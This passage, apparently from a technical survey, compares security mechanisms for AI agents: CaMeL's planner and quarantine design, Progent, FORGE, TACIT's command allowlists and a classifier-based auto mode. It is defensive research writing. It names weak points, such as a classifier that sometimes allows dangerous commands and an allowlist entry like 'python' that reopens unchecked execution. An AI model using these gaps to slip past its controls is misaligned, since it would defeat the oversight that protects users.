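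Zhou and colleagues suggest that strict policies can reduce the number of approvals, because the user needs to decide only about calls the policy can't clear. That works if the policy clears most calls. With CaMeL's policies on, about three quarters of the Slack tasks failed, and if each failure became a question for the user, the approval fatigue that auto mode was meant to solve would soon return. CaMeL's questions could at least be more informative than ordinary permission prompts. For example, one could show Ana that the address came from the meeting notes and that its owner has no access to the document.

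### Generality and inspectability

Policy languages differ in how much freedom they leave the agent. Progent, as *ConfGuard* describes it, limits an agent's tool permissions to those it needs and prevents an attack from widening them. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), adds rules about the history of events, including those that involve several agents. Both check calls when the agent acts, but CaMeL also requires the agent to plan before it reads. ELBA and TACIT drop that requirement, so their agents can respond to what they find, and rely on the programming language to reject forbidden actions.

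All these systems depend on tools with known effects, such as `send_email`. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists as an open problem how to constrain both values that never appear in a web request or tool call and effects hidden behind a request that looks valid.

Auto mode, by contrast, lets the agent propose any shell command and uses a classifier to judge it. The agent can therefore do almost anything a programmer can, but Anthropic accepts that the classifier will sometimes allow a dangerous command or block a harmless one. CaMeL applies its policies without such errors of judgement, but the user has to give up tasks that the restricted language can't express or that the policies forbid. This may matter little for an agent that issues refunds and sends reminders, since a few narrow tools cover that work.

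CaMeL's restrictions are a major drawback in software development. An agent that repairs a program has to run the tests, read the error and decide what to change, but CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to read the error. The quarantined model could read it and propose new code, but that code would count as untrusted, and running it would undo much of the protection.

TACIT's results are more encouraging. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems. But the agent still had to start outside programs, and TACIT's compiler can't check what those do. Odersky and colleagues instead limit these programs with a list of permitted commands. They advise developers to permit only specific commands, such as `git diff`, and to add a sandbox where security is critical. If a developer put `python`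 on the list, the agent could again run almost any program unchecked.
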